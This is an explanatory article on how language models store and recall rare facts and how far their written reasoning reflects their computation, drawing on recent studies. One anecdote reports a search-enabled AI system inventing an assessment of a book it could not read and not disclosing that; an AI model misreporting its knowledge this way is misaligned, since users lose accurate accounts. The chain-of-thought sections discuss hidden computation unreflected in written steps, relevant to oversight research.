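# How fast recall of obscure facts can pass for reasoning in AI systems

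## Recall, reasoning and understanding

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask them about every subject, including many questions whose answer appears in only one old paper or one paragraph of a specialist manual, and a correct answer often arrives within seconds. The program may have found the answer on a web page it had just opened, learned it in training, or worked it out after the question arrived. The wording can be identical in all three cases, so a reader who is new to the fact cannot easily tell which one occurred.

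People could mistake recall for reasoning before there were computers. The mathematician G. H. Hardy told a story about visiting his collaborator Srinivasa Ramanujan in hospital. Hardy had come in a taxi numbered 1729 and remarked that the number seemed dull. Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number expressible as the sum of two cubes in two different ways (9³ + 10³ and 12³ + 1³). *The 1729 K3 Surface* (Ono and Trebat-Leder, 2015) points out that Ramanujan had written the fact down before he came to England, and that Frénicle de Bessy had noticed it in 1657. Hardy could not have learned this from the reply itself, which sounds like a discovery made on the spot.

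The same ambiguity arises in experiments on language models. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models sometimes give the right answer to a school mathematics problem without any written working. The model may have worked out the answer internally, or it may have seen the problem in training and repeated the solution.

### How a language model produces an answer

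A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jiang (2026), in *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a lecture at Argonne National Laboratory, uses the phrase "The cat sat on the". The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, for example 0.41 to "mat", 0.19 to "floor" and 0.11 to "sofa". The program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text, hundreds or thousands of times for a long answer.

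The calculation depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that hold what the model has learned. The program first converts each token into a list of numbers. A fixed stack of layers then transforms these lists. In an operation called attention, each token can draw information from earlier ones, as when "it" in a sentence about a tired animal draws information from "animal". A forward pass is one run through the stack, from the text so far to the probabilities for the next token.

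Training sets a model's weights. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the process as guessing, checking and updating. Given the word "Mary", the model assigns probabilities to possible next words. The training program compares these with the actual next word in "Mary had a little lamb" and adjusts the weights to make "had" more probable next time. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. A model will predict the continuation of "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named" much better if its weights somehow carry the name Kate Winslet, so training leaves facts in the weights as a by-product, without anyone entering them one by one. Training leaves errors too. Jiang warns that a model asked for a job script for Argonne's Aurora supercomputer may fluently produce commands for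 a different machine's scheduling software.

A forward pass has the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. As Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers who test models, a single pass can therefore carry out a fixed sequence of operations but cannot keep going for as long as a problem needs. A chain of thought gets round this limit. The model writes intermediate results as text before its final answer, and every later pass takes that text as input, so a harder problem can have more steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed, in an idealized setting, that as the input grows, a model that may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any computation that takes t(n) steps on a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. Leading models now have chain of thought built in as a "thinking"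 mode, which users can turn up or down.

Many systems can also consult outside documents. The software around the model sends a query to a search engine and adds the results to the model's input, without changing the model's weights.

Search can greatly improve a model's accuracy on rare facts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of accuracy tests from Google, includes separate tests with and without search. The test without search allowed no tools and asked for single facts, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). Wikipedia contained every answer, but the researchers kept only questions that five openly available models had all got wrong. The other test gave every model the same search engine. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% without search and 73.2% with it; Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The tests used different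 questions, so each model's rise is only a rough guide to the effect of search, and newer models have replaced both. Still, the gap between the two models was 46 points without search and 11 with it. A correct answer from a system with search reveals very little about what the model's weights contain.

### From memorization to reasoning

Retrieval means producing an answer that already existed somewhere. It is called recall when the answer comes from the model's weights, and search when it comes from a document the model opens while answering. Reasoning means reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps that support it, including in cases that are new to the system.

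Memorization is narrower than recall. Nwadike and colleagues define it as the ability to reproduce a previously observed sequence of tokens almost exactly, which typically works only if the wording changes little. Their sample question is what to call the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and a person who had never heard that label could not work it out by thinking.

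They place a middle tier above memorization and call it comprehension, by which they mean learned associations that hold up under paraphrase but need no chain of steps. In their example, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include a race track, the desert and populated areas. The link between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right one. This technical sense of comprehension falls well short of what most people mean by understanding. Such associations can also work in only one direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) cites earlier work by Berglund and colleagues in which models that had learned "A is B" frequently failed to infer "B is A", which looks more like a one-way lookup than inference from a fact.

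Reasoning, on the definition that Nwadike and colleagues give, is the search for a connection between the concepts in a question and the concepts in an answer, by way of intermediate concepts. Having several steps is not sufficient. The choice of each step has to depend on how the previous ones turned out, and so does the decision to stop. Their example describes a study in which a special education programme improved young children's chances at school, from which someone concludes that a similar programme would help all children. The task is to pick, from four statements, the one that exposes the flaw. A solver has to work out what the conclusion takes for granted and try the options against it, until one fits: many of the children had already received some other education. The definition has a long ancestry. John Locke described reasoning as what the mind does when it cannot compare two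 ideas directly and has to look for others to put between them. (This hunt for steps has nothing to do with searching the web, though the guide uses the word "search" for it.)

Most answers fall somewhere between pure recall and pure reasoning. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, put verbatim recitation of long passages at one end and reasoning from scratch at the other, with a "much richer spectrum of behaviors" in between. For example, a model memorizes that Paris is the capital of France, but this knowledge does not depend on any particular sentence in the training text. A model can also reach new conclusions by logical deduction, using rules it may have memorized.

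Recombining retrieved facts belongs in this middle ground. One question in Cheng and colleagues' search test asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, one British, one Moroccan and one Danish, which is 5821. A system can retrieve each birth year, but hardly anyone would have had reason to publish the total. A system that answers correctly by identifying the three men and adding their birth years has produced something new in a very weak sense.

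Practice moves a task from reasoning towards recall without changing the task. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain kind and another that has seen ten thousand. The first may have to work out the next problem, while the second may need little more than a familiar pattern. Whether a question requires reasoning therefore depends on what the system has seen before, and nobody can tell from the question alone. For most commercial models, that information is not public.

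Some evidence from inside a model suggests that the everyday boundary between recall and reasoning is in the wrong place. Merullo and colleagues, who work at the AI research company Goodfire, removed the parts of an open language model's weights that they had linked to verbatim recitation. The model got worse at recalling facts and also at arithmetic, which most people would call reasoning. Its logical reasoning held up, as did its ability to answer factual questions from a supplied text. The model was small, with seven billion weights, and the result may not carry over to much larger ones. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the two abilities use separate machinery.

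### One question answered four ways

Consider a small puzzle: in how many ways can 2×1 dominoes cover a 3×8 rectangle? The answer is 153.

A system can find that number by search. SPOJ (2009), a site of programming exercises, has a page on the puzzle that gives sample answers of 3, 153 and 2131 for boards of length 2, 8 and 12. The system opens the page and copies 153. Only an observer with access to the log can see the query and the page, because the reply contains just the number.

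A model without a search tool may recall the same number if that page or a similar one was in its training text. The observer then sees "153", perhaps in a confident sentence, and has no log to check. The SPOJ page has no sample answer for a 3×10 board, for which the correct number is 571. A model that had memorized the page's three sample answers and nothing else about the puzzle could not recall that number.

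The system might instead remember a method. The puzzle is a standard exercise (one commenter on the SPOJ page calls it "classic"), and it has a short rule. Write T(n) for the number of ways to cover a 3×n board, where n is even. Then

T(n) = 4T(n − 2) − T(n − 4).

The starting values are T(0) = 1, since there is one way to cover an empty board, and T(2) = 3. The rule gives 4×3 − 1 = 11 for length 4, 4×11 − 3 = 41 for length 6, and 4×41 − 11 = 153 for length 8. The rule came from memory, but the arithmetic had to be worked out. The same rule works for a 3×10 or 3×80 board, although reaching length 80 one step at a time takes 39 applications instead of three, so a written chain of thought becomes useful. The observer can easily check the working, but it doesn't show why the rule holds.

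Finally, a solver who has never seen the rule can derive one. Move along a covered board from the left and stop at the first vertical line that no domino straddles. The block to the left of that line has length 2, 4, 6 or 8, because an odd length would give it an odd number of squares. A block of length 2 has three coverings. A longer block has exactly two: its first column must hold one upright domino, at the top or at the bottom, and after that choice there is only one way to continue without closing the block too early. Counting by the length of the first block gives

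T(8) = 3T(6) + 2T(4) + 2T(2) + 2T(0).

The same argument for shorter boards gives T(4) = 11 and T(6) = 41, so T(8) = 123 + 22 + 6 + 2 = 153. Subtracting the formula for T(n − 2) from the formula for T(n) gives the short rule above.

The observer can now test every line of the argument. The test shows that the argument is sound, but not that the model worked it out itself. Derivations like this one appear in textbooks and lecture notes, and a model could reproduce one from its weights as readily as the number. If the system prints only its final answer, the observer has no argument to test, and all four routes give the same three-digit number. This is why Nwadike and colleagues object to judging reasoning by final answers alone.

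### Origin, ability and understanding

Disputes about an impressive answer tend to mix several questions. One is where the answer came from, which is a question about a single event, answered with historical evidence such as tool logs, training text and publication dates. People got the origin wrong in October 2025, when they announced that AI had solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The AI had found the solutions in published papers.

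Whether a system can reason has to be judged across many cases, especially unfamiliar ones, so one retrieved answer is not evidence that it can't. Ramanujan remembered the fact about 1729, and nobody infers from this that he could not do number theory. Ono and Trebat-Leder describe a page of his "lost notebook" that gives a method for generating infinitely many near misses to Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, including 1729. Merullo and colleagues already took the general point as given for language models in 2025. Results on novel tasks near the frontier of human ability are strong evidence that memorization is not the whole explanation, while long verbatim recitations show that models also memorize. It is harder to tell whether a model recalled a particular answer or reasoned its way to it.

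The difference between recall and reasoning matters in practice because a retrieved answer is as good as its source, while a system that reasons well may be useful where no source exists. The introduction to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, links the distinction to what people can trust AI to do and how closely they need to supervise it. Mitchell argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

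"Understanding" means a grasp of a subject that goes beyond giving correct answers, but people disagree about what it involves. A student can apply the domino rule correctly to a board of any length without knowing why the rule contains a 4. Most teachers would say this student is missing something. If that something is an ability, such as deriving the rule or adapting it to a board with two corners cut off, more testing would show that the student lacks it. Philosophers who think understanding requires something other than abilities would not accept any such test as decisive. According to CSET, experts "disagree fiercely" about whether the word "understanding" suits machine learning models at all, though they agree that the models learn statistical representations of language. Whether a system is conscious is a separate question.

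## How a language model stores and recalls rare facts

A language model's weights are numbers used in multiplication, and none of them is an entry that reads "3×8 board: 153". The model can recall that answer to the domino puzzle only when a program runs the question through the model's layers. Researchers have learned a good deal about how this recall works, mostly by interfering with small open models while they complete short factual sentences.

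### From a name to a fact

A language model should continue the sentence "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Each layer of the model adds something to each token's list of numbers, partly through attention to earlier tokens and partly through a feed-forward component that works on each token separately.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Mor Geva and colleagues pointed out that the feed-forward part has almost the same form as a key-value memory, an earlier design for neural networks. For a token with the list x, its output is

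f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + f(x·k₃)v₃ + …

Each key k is a row of weights that gives a large product when x contains a particular pattern. The function f turns negative products into zero, and the layer then adds up the values v, each multiplied by the result for its key. The researchers conjectured that the keys respond to patterns in the text, while the values raise the probability of the tokens that usually come next. Many keys can respond at once, so the output is a blend of many values rather than a single record.

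Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers that matter when a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They ran each sentence normally, then again with random noise added to the name, which made the right answer less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the list of numbers for one token at one layer to its values from the normal run. If "Seattle" became likely again, that list carried information the answer depended on.

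Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the list at the last token of the name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward parts accounted for most of this effect. The researchers then changed the weights of one middle feed-forward layer so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris.

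Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe recall as a sequence of steps that starts with identifying what a name refers to. "Jordan" could be a country or a basketball player, and *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealized case in which the model combines information about the name at that token and then retrieves facts such as "plays basketball". Geva and colleagues found that GPT-2's early and middle feed-forward layers added associations to the last token of a name. For "Iron Man" these included Marvel, Ultron and Stark. Nearly half of the 50 words most strongly associated with a name at that token were words that Wikipedia uses in writing about the subject. Cancelling the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers cut that share by about 88%.

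A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the list at "Music" cannot depend on the words "is owned by". The model retrieves a range of facts about the company before it has processed which one is needed. Next, information about the relation, here ownership, moves to the last position in the sentence. Attention in the later layers then uses this information to pick one of the facts. Geva and colleagues saw this last step in 68% of GPT-2's predictions. Before this step, the right answer ranked on average about 1,000th among the words that the name's list favoured.

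Later work has kept the rough order of these steps but casts doubt on the idea that each fact is stored in one place. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers two newer models need to complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They let only selected layers process Merkel's name and replaced the activity of the skipped layers with activity the model had produced for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it could do without the skipped layers. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most could also be recalled using at least one other set of layers.

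How much each type of layer contributes to recall also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers do. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) finds that when the right answer depends on a date, information travels along two parallel routes, one through the name and one straight from the date to the final position.

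The editing result was also narrower than it first looked. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) uses the same method and gets GPT-2 XL to name Rome as the capital of Canada, but such edits carry over poorly to synonyms and to the same fact stated in reverse. A person who came to believe that Rome was Canada's capital would change many other answers too. The edit seems to have changed a link between particular words, which is less than most people mean by a belief.

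### How much the weights can hold

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that a language model can store about two bits per weight, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, cite this figure as the link between a model's size and the number of facts it can store. Morris and colleagues (2025) arrived at about 3.6 bits per weight.

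The two teams measured different things. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and counted only the information about each person, such as a birth date or an employer. To recall it, a model also had to learn the language of the biographies and connect each name with the right details. Morris and colleagues used random strings, which have no grammar or meaning, so a model could use its whole capacity to store them. Their number is closer to the most a model can hold, but Allen-Zhu and Li's lower number is a better guide to how many facts it can store. Reaching even two bits per parameter took about a thousand exposures to each fact in training. With a hundred exposures, the figure fell to about one bit.

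At two bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights could store 250 gigabytes, or 450 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per weight. Picking one answer out of a million possibilities takes about 20 bits, so a model could fit 100 billion such answers in 250 gigabytes if it stored nothing else. It also needs some of that space for grammar, programming and its other abilities, and both per-weight figures come from far smaller models. Still, the estimate makes it unsurprising that a large model can produce facts that hardly any reader has come across.

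The model cannot keep everything in its training text. Ten trillion tokens of English, at roughly four characters each, come to about 40 terabytes, or 160 times as much as the model can hold. Compression narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Training has no explicit step for choosing what to keep. It adjusts the weights a little each time a passage comes up, so a fact that appears in thousands of documents leaves a much stronger trace than one that appears twice.

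### Why rarity matters

Kandpal and colleagues found this pattern in an earlier generation of models. They counted the training documents that mentioned the people or things in each question, and saw that accuracy rose strongly with the count.

Smith and colleagues have since measured the effects of size and rarity together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, without search, and had an automated service check some 8,900 results. Each reference got a score for accuracy and relevance, with 1 as the maximum. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the scores roughly followed

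quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P stands for the number of weights in billions, S for the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ for an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The ratio of the first two coefficients is about 3.2. On this fit, making a model ten times larger helps about as much as making the topic 10^3.2, or roughly 1,600, times better documented.

One proposed explanation for why larger models recall more rare facts is interference. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has separate directions to put them in, so the concepts overlap and each adds a little noise to the others. This noise obscures rare facts more than frequent ones. A larger model has more room, so its concepts overlap less and it can recall some of the rare facts that a smaller model loses. This fits the finding that larger models recalled less famous papers. The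 papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations in the version with 8 billion weights and 806 in the version with 405 billion.

The formula explains only about 60% of the variation, and the number of published works is a proxy for training data that nobody outside the companies can inspect. The first author also co-founded the checking service, but when the other authors compared it with human reviewers, it never passed a fabricated reference as real.

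Rarity still mattered for the best model in the test, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights. It scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. The smaller topic also offers fewer good references to choose from. By the formula, a model would need tens of trillions of weights to score 0.90 on the second topic.

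A rare fact here means one that seldom appears in the training text, and a fact can be unfamiliar to most readers without being rare in this sense. In an informal test in 2026, leading models scored close to 100% on seventeen questions about *Wings of Fire*, a series of children's fantasy novels, and did better than a devoted young fan. Claude had written the questions, which probably helped the models' scores. Few adults could answer any of the questions, but the web has a lot of text about popular novels.

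### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

When a model gets a rare fact wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it. An ordinary test cannot distinguish between the two. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google Research and the Technion, introduced a test that roughly can. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each, so that they could classify the facts as well as mark the answers. One example is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

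To find out whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, usually about 100 words, and had it complete the sentence. In a second task, they replaced the last sentence with a question. They turned thinking off so the model could not work out the answer in writing, and sampled eight responses to each question. They counted a fact as encoded, meaning stored, if most of the gradable responses on either task were right.

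The test for knowing a fact was stricter than the test for storing it. The model had to answer four questions without the passage: two in the original direction (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). To pass, it had to get all four right most of the time. The researchers ran these questions with thinking on and off. A fact could therefore be missing, stored but never recalled, recalled directly, or recalled only with thinking. In a fifth, less common case, a model failed the storage test but got the fact right with thinking, perhaps by inference or a good guess.

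The researchers collected about 4.5 million responses from 13 models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, two leading models at the time, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. In models built to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and at most about 20% of those that had failed the storage test. One would expect a smaller difference if thinking mainly helped models deduce answers, since none of the facts needed a chain of steps. The researchers conclude that thinking mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

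Increasing a model's size alone helped it store facts more than it helped it recall them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at one billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, while failed recall caused a growing share of the remaining errors.

Part of the gap between storing and knowing comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on one of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A model that had a 92% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, would fall short of knowing about 28% of the facts. The passage may also help a model infer an answer that it has not stored, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess.

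Other results are harder to attribute to definitions. Under the same rules, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones. GPT-5 also did worse on reverse questions (74%) than on direct ones (82.9%). But models could often recognise an answer they failed to produce, and when they could choose from a list, they did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones.

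These results are more optimistic than those for scholarly references, where the best model scored below one half on a thinly documented topic. The two studies use different definitions of rare. Even a little-visited Wikipedia page belongs to a source that developers are likely to favour in training and that other sites often copy or paraphrase. Calderon and colleagues note that their findings may not apply to other kinds of text. A model may well not have stored facts from outside Wikipedia, such as the contents of an uncited paper.

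In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons why thinking helps a model answer questions that have nothing to work out. The first is that thinking gives the model more computation. They replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler. Accuracy declined beyond around 2,000 tokens of filler, and real thinking did better than filler of any length.

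The rest of the benefit came from related facts. Without thinking first, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off and supplied the list, leaving out the line containing the answer, and the model was right again. When they replaced the list with meaningless filler, it named the seventh king.

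The same process can also produce wrong answers, because the intermediate facts a model recalls may be false. On the hard questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every intermediate fact was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

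### What a fast answer reveals

Most people would need to look up who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Someone who immediately says "Tommy Morgan" has probably spent years with television music or the harmonica, and a listener can reasonably expect that person to know much more. In people, quick recall of an obscure fact is decent evidence of expertise because it usually takes a lot of study.

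For each token, a language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for every weight it uses. Many large models use only some of their weights on any one token, but the amount of computation is about the same whether the next word is "Paris" or the name of a forgotten session musician. Longer texts and longer answers take more computation. Learning the facts took far more, but that happened during training, where the user doesn't see it.

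The speed of an obscure answer mostly reflects the hardware and the number of tokens. A model that answers quickly may know a lot about the subject, or little beyond that one fact. Speed does not rule out reasoning either, because a model can do some computation beyond recall in a single pass, such as chaining two recalled facts.

A slow answer is not much better evidence of reasoning than a fast one. Models often take longer to answer questions about rare facts when thinking is on, but they may spend that time trying to recall the fact. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini in what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Its thinking only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not carry out, yet it then gave the right year, 2018. Gemini also answered correctly when meaningless filler of the same length replaced the thinking,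 so the apparent deliberation had contributed only time.

### Invented answers about obscure subjects

A language model always produces probabilities for the next token, whereas a database with no matching record can return an empty result. The model can learn to write "I don't know", but that response has to be more probable than the plausible alternatives. When the trace of a specific fact is too weak, the model still has broader patterns to draw on, such as what a reference looks like, which surnames are common, and what biographers tend to write about headmasters.

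Among the smallest models that Smith and colleagues tested, Llama 3.2 1B cited Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* in nine of its political science references, eight times with different years. Qwen3 8B used the surname Smith in its references for all 24 topics. Larger models make subtler mistakes, such as naming a real paper with the wrong journal or year. These are harder to catch because a reader who looks up the title will find that the paper exists.

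Thelwall (2026), in *Do large language models know basic facts about journal articles?*, gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021 and asked for basic details about them, without web search. The model named the right journal for 32.6% of the most highly cited articles and 2.7% of the uncited ones. For the larger ChatGPT 4.1, the figures were 56.8% and 6.4%. When 4o-mini was asked for the first author's institution, one of its most common answers was "University of XYZ".

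These results are better evidence of weak recall than of a habit of bluffing, because Thelwall had told the models to guess. When he asked ChatGPT in early trials to "report" the details instead, it often left fields blank. The wording of a request can therefore determine whether a model that lacks a fact leaves a blank or gives a confident answer. Both models are also now old.

Newer systems with search can make less obvious mistakes. One user bought a second-hand copy of *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of an English headmaster, which had a print run of 2,000 and apparently has no digital edition. The user asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its opinion of the book's description of Fry's cricketing abilities. The system found an online school register that listed Fry in the cricket team in 1869 and 1870. It then described Winterbottom's assessment as slightly generous and attributed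 this to the biographer's admiration for Fry.

The user reported that the system's comments bore almost no relation to what the book says, and that the system did not disclose at any reasoning setting that it had no access to the text. When the user added a request for humility and no unsupported claims, the system admitted this at only one setting. The user has kept the passage private in order to reuse the question, so others would need a copy of the book to check. Search correctly found the details about Fry in real records, and those details made the invented account of the book more convincing.

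## What the written-out reasoning shows

For most users, the best everyday sign that a model is reasoning is its written working. A bare "153" could be recall, while a page that counts dominoes block by block and ends in 153 looks like a record of how the model got there. But the written steps may not match the computation inside the model, and the answer may not depend on them. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly by altering or removing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

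### How models come to write their working

Chains of thought started as a prompting trick. In 2022 researchers noticed that models made fewer mistakes on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt included examples with the working written out, or just the words "think step by step". According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, developers then trained models to write out their reasoning unprompted, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, dates the company's first convincing results with this kind of training to mid-2023.

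The training starts with an ordinary language model and a set of problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes some intermediate text and then an answer. If the answer is right, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make both the text and the answer more likely. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) point out that this procedure typically doesn't evaluate the intermediate text itself. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero, muddled reasoning that happened to end in the right answer counted as much as flawless reasoning. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training gives models an incentive to write reasoning that faithfully reflects how they reach their answers.

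The training does favour text that helps the model reach the right answer, and written intermediate results can help without any readable explanation around them. A model that knows the short rule for the domino puzzle needs only "11, 41" written down to produce 153. *State over Tokens* (2025) generalises this idea by distinguishing the tokens, which carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next, from the English that a reader sees in them. The tokens can carry that state even if the English describes the computation poorly.

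*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) supports this account with an experiment on arithmetic, in which accuracy depended on the intermediate results in the chains and hardly at all on the prose around them. Deleting everything except numbers and symbols made little difference to accuracy. When a single special token replaced each written number, models did slightly better still on one set of multiplication problems, but worse on another task with larger numbers.

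### Working copied from the wrong problem

A long chain of thought is hard to check line by line because ordinary language can be read in several ways. Valmeekam and colleagues, from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, therefore used the task of finding a path through a 30×30 maze. A standard algorithm called A* solves such mazes by keeping a list of cells to explore and always taking the one with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance to go. The researchers had the algorithm print a line each time it added a cell to the list or finished with one, which produced a trace of the search that a program could check operation by operation.

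They then trained small models from scratch, each with about 380 million weights, on 500,000 mazes. One model was trained only on mazes and their solutions. Another was also given the A* trace, placed between the maze and the solution. A third was given shuffled traces, so each maze came with its correct solution but the trace of a search through a different maze.

On new mazes of the same type, the model trained without traces found a valid path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces and 83.3% for the one trained on shuffled traces. On cave-like mazes that contain loops, the success rate was 89.1% with shuffled traces and 56.2% with correct ones. The models trained on shuffled traces never produced a valid trace for the maze they were given.

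Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes found the right path after an invalid search. For the cave-like mazes, 81.1% of the traces that preceded a valid path were valid. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that developers use for reasoning models. The share of valid paths rose to 89.1%, but the share of those paths preceded by a valid trace fell to 43.4%.

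Trace length was no better a guide. The rank correlation between trace length and a maze's difficulty for A* was 0.98 on mazes of the type used in training, but 0.02 on cave-like mazes, which were new to the model. A long chain of thought on an unfamiliar problem may therefore indicate very little about how much work the problem required.

The researchers changed the training data. The results are sometimes overstated, as if the researchers had replaced a working model's reasoning with nonsense and done no harm. A model that has learned to rely on correct steps might fail badly if someone replaced them. The experiment does establish that intermediate text can raise accuracy a great deal even when it isn't about the problem. The researchers got largely similar results when they fine-tuned an existing model with eight billion weights.

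### Dots in place of words

If the content of the written reasoning can be irrelevant, blank text might work just as well. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman of New York University tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) with a puzzle called 3SUM. The model gets a list of numbers and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For example, 15, 75 and 20 qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 5 + 5 + 0 both end in zero.

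A tiny four-layer model given twelve three-digit inputs scored 66%, close to chance, when it had to answer immediately. With a row of dots between the question and the answer, it scored 100%. The dots contain no information, but each one gives the model another position at which to compute. The model can use one dot to add a pair of numbers, and a later layer can check whether any third number completes the pair.

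The model learned this only with special training. Half of its training examples had to spell out the sums of pairs in a form that it could compute in parallel. Training on dots alone did not help, and training on chains in which each step depended on an earlier result failed to help in almost every run. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots.

In theory, dots can also help only so much. They add room for parallel work, but the model can't use them to feed a result back in as new input, so the number of consecutive operations stays fixed. A written chain lets the model feed results back, which it must do to solve problems that need a long enough series of dependent steps. For those problems, some of the written tokens must carry real information, whatever they appear to mean in English.

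Larger models can benefit from filler without the special training. Gekhman and colleagues found that meaningless filler improved Gemini's recall, and *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports similar gains on small calculations. The tests used two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. In one of these systems, the first unknown is 51, the second is twice the first minus 21, and the question asks for three times the second minus 79. The second unknown is therefore 81, and the answer is 164.

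The researchers also followed the hidden calculation by converting the model's internal activity at each dot into the highest-scoring token. When DeepSeek had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both atomic numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled both facts and failed to combine them.

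To test whether this activity affected the answer, researchers copied it from one system of equations into another that used the same arithmetic but had a different intermediate value. The first problem's answer then rose from about 236th to 15th place among the model's candidate answers to the second problem. In 6.4% of cases, the model gave the first problem's answer. More often, copying the activity only disrupted the result. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that the model carried out several connected steps while the text showed only a row of dots.

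DeepSeek also solved the equations by writing out its steps, in a format the researchers had set by example. In these solutions, each value appeared in the model's internal activity just before the model wrote it down. For these short calculations, at least, the written steps followed the computation.

### Which steps the answer depends on

Real chains of thought are longer and messier than that. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, scored how much each step in a chain matters. They slightly change the numbers in a step, stop the chain there, and ask the model for its final answer. The more this changes the model's confidence in its original answer, the higher the step's score.

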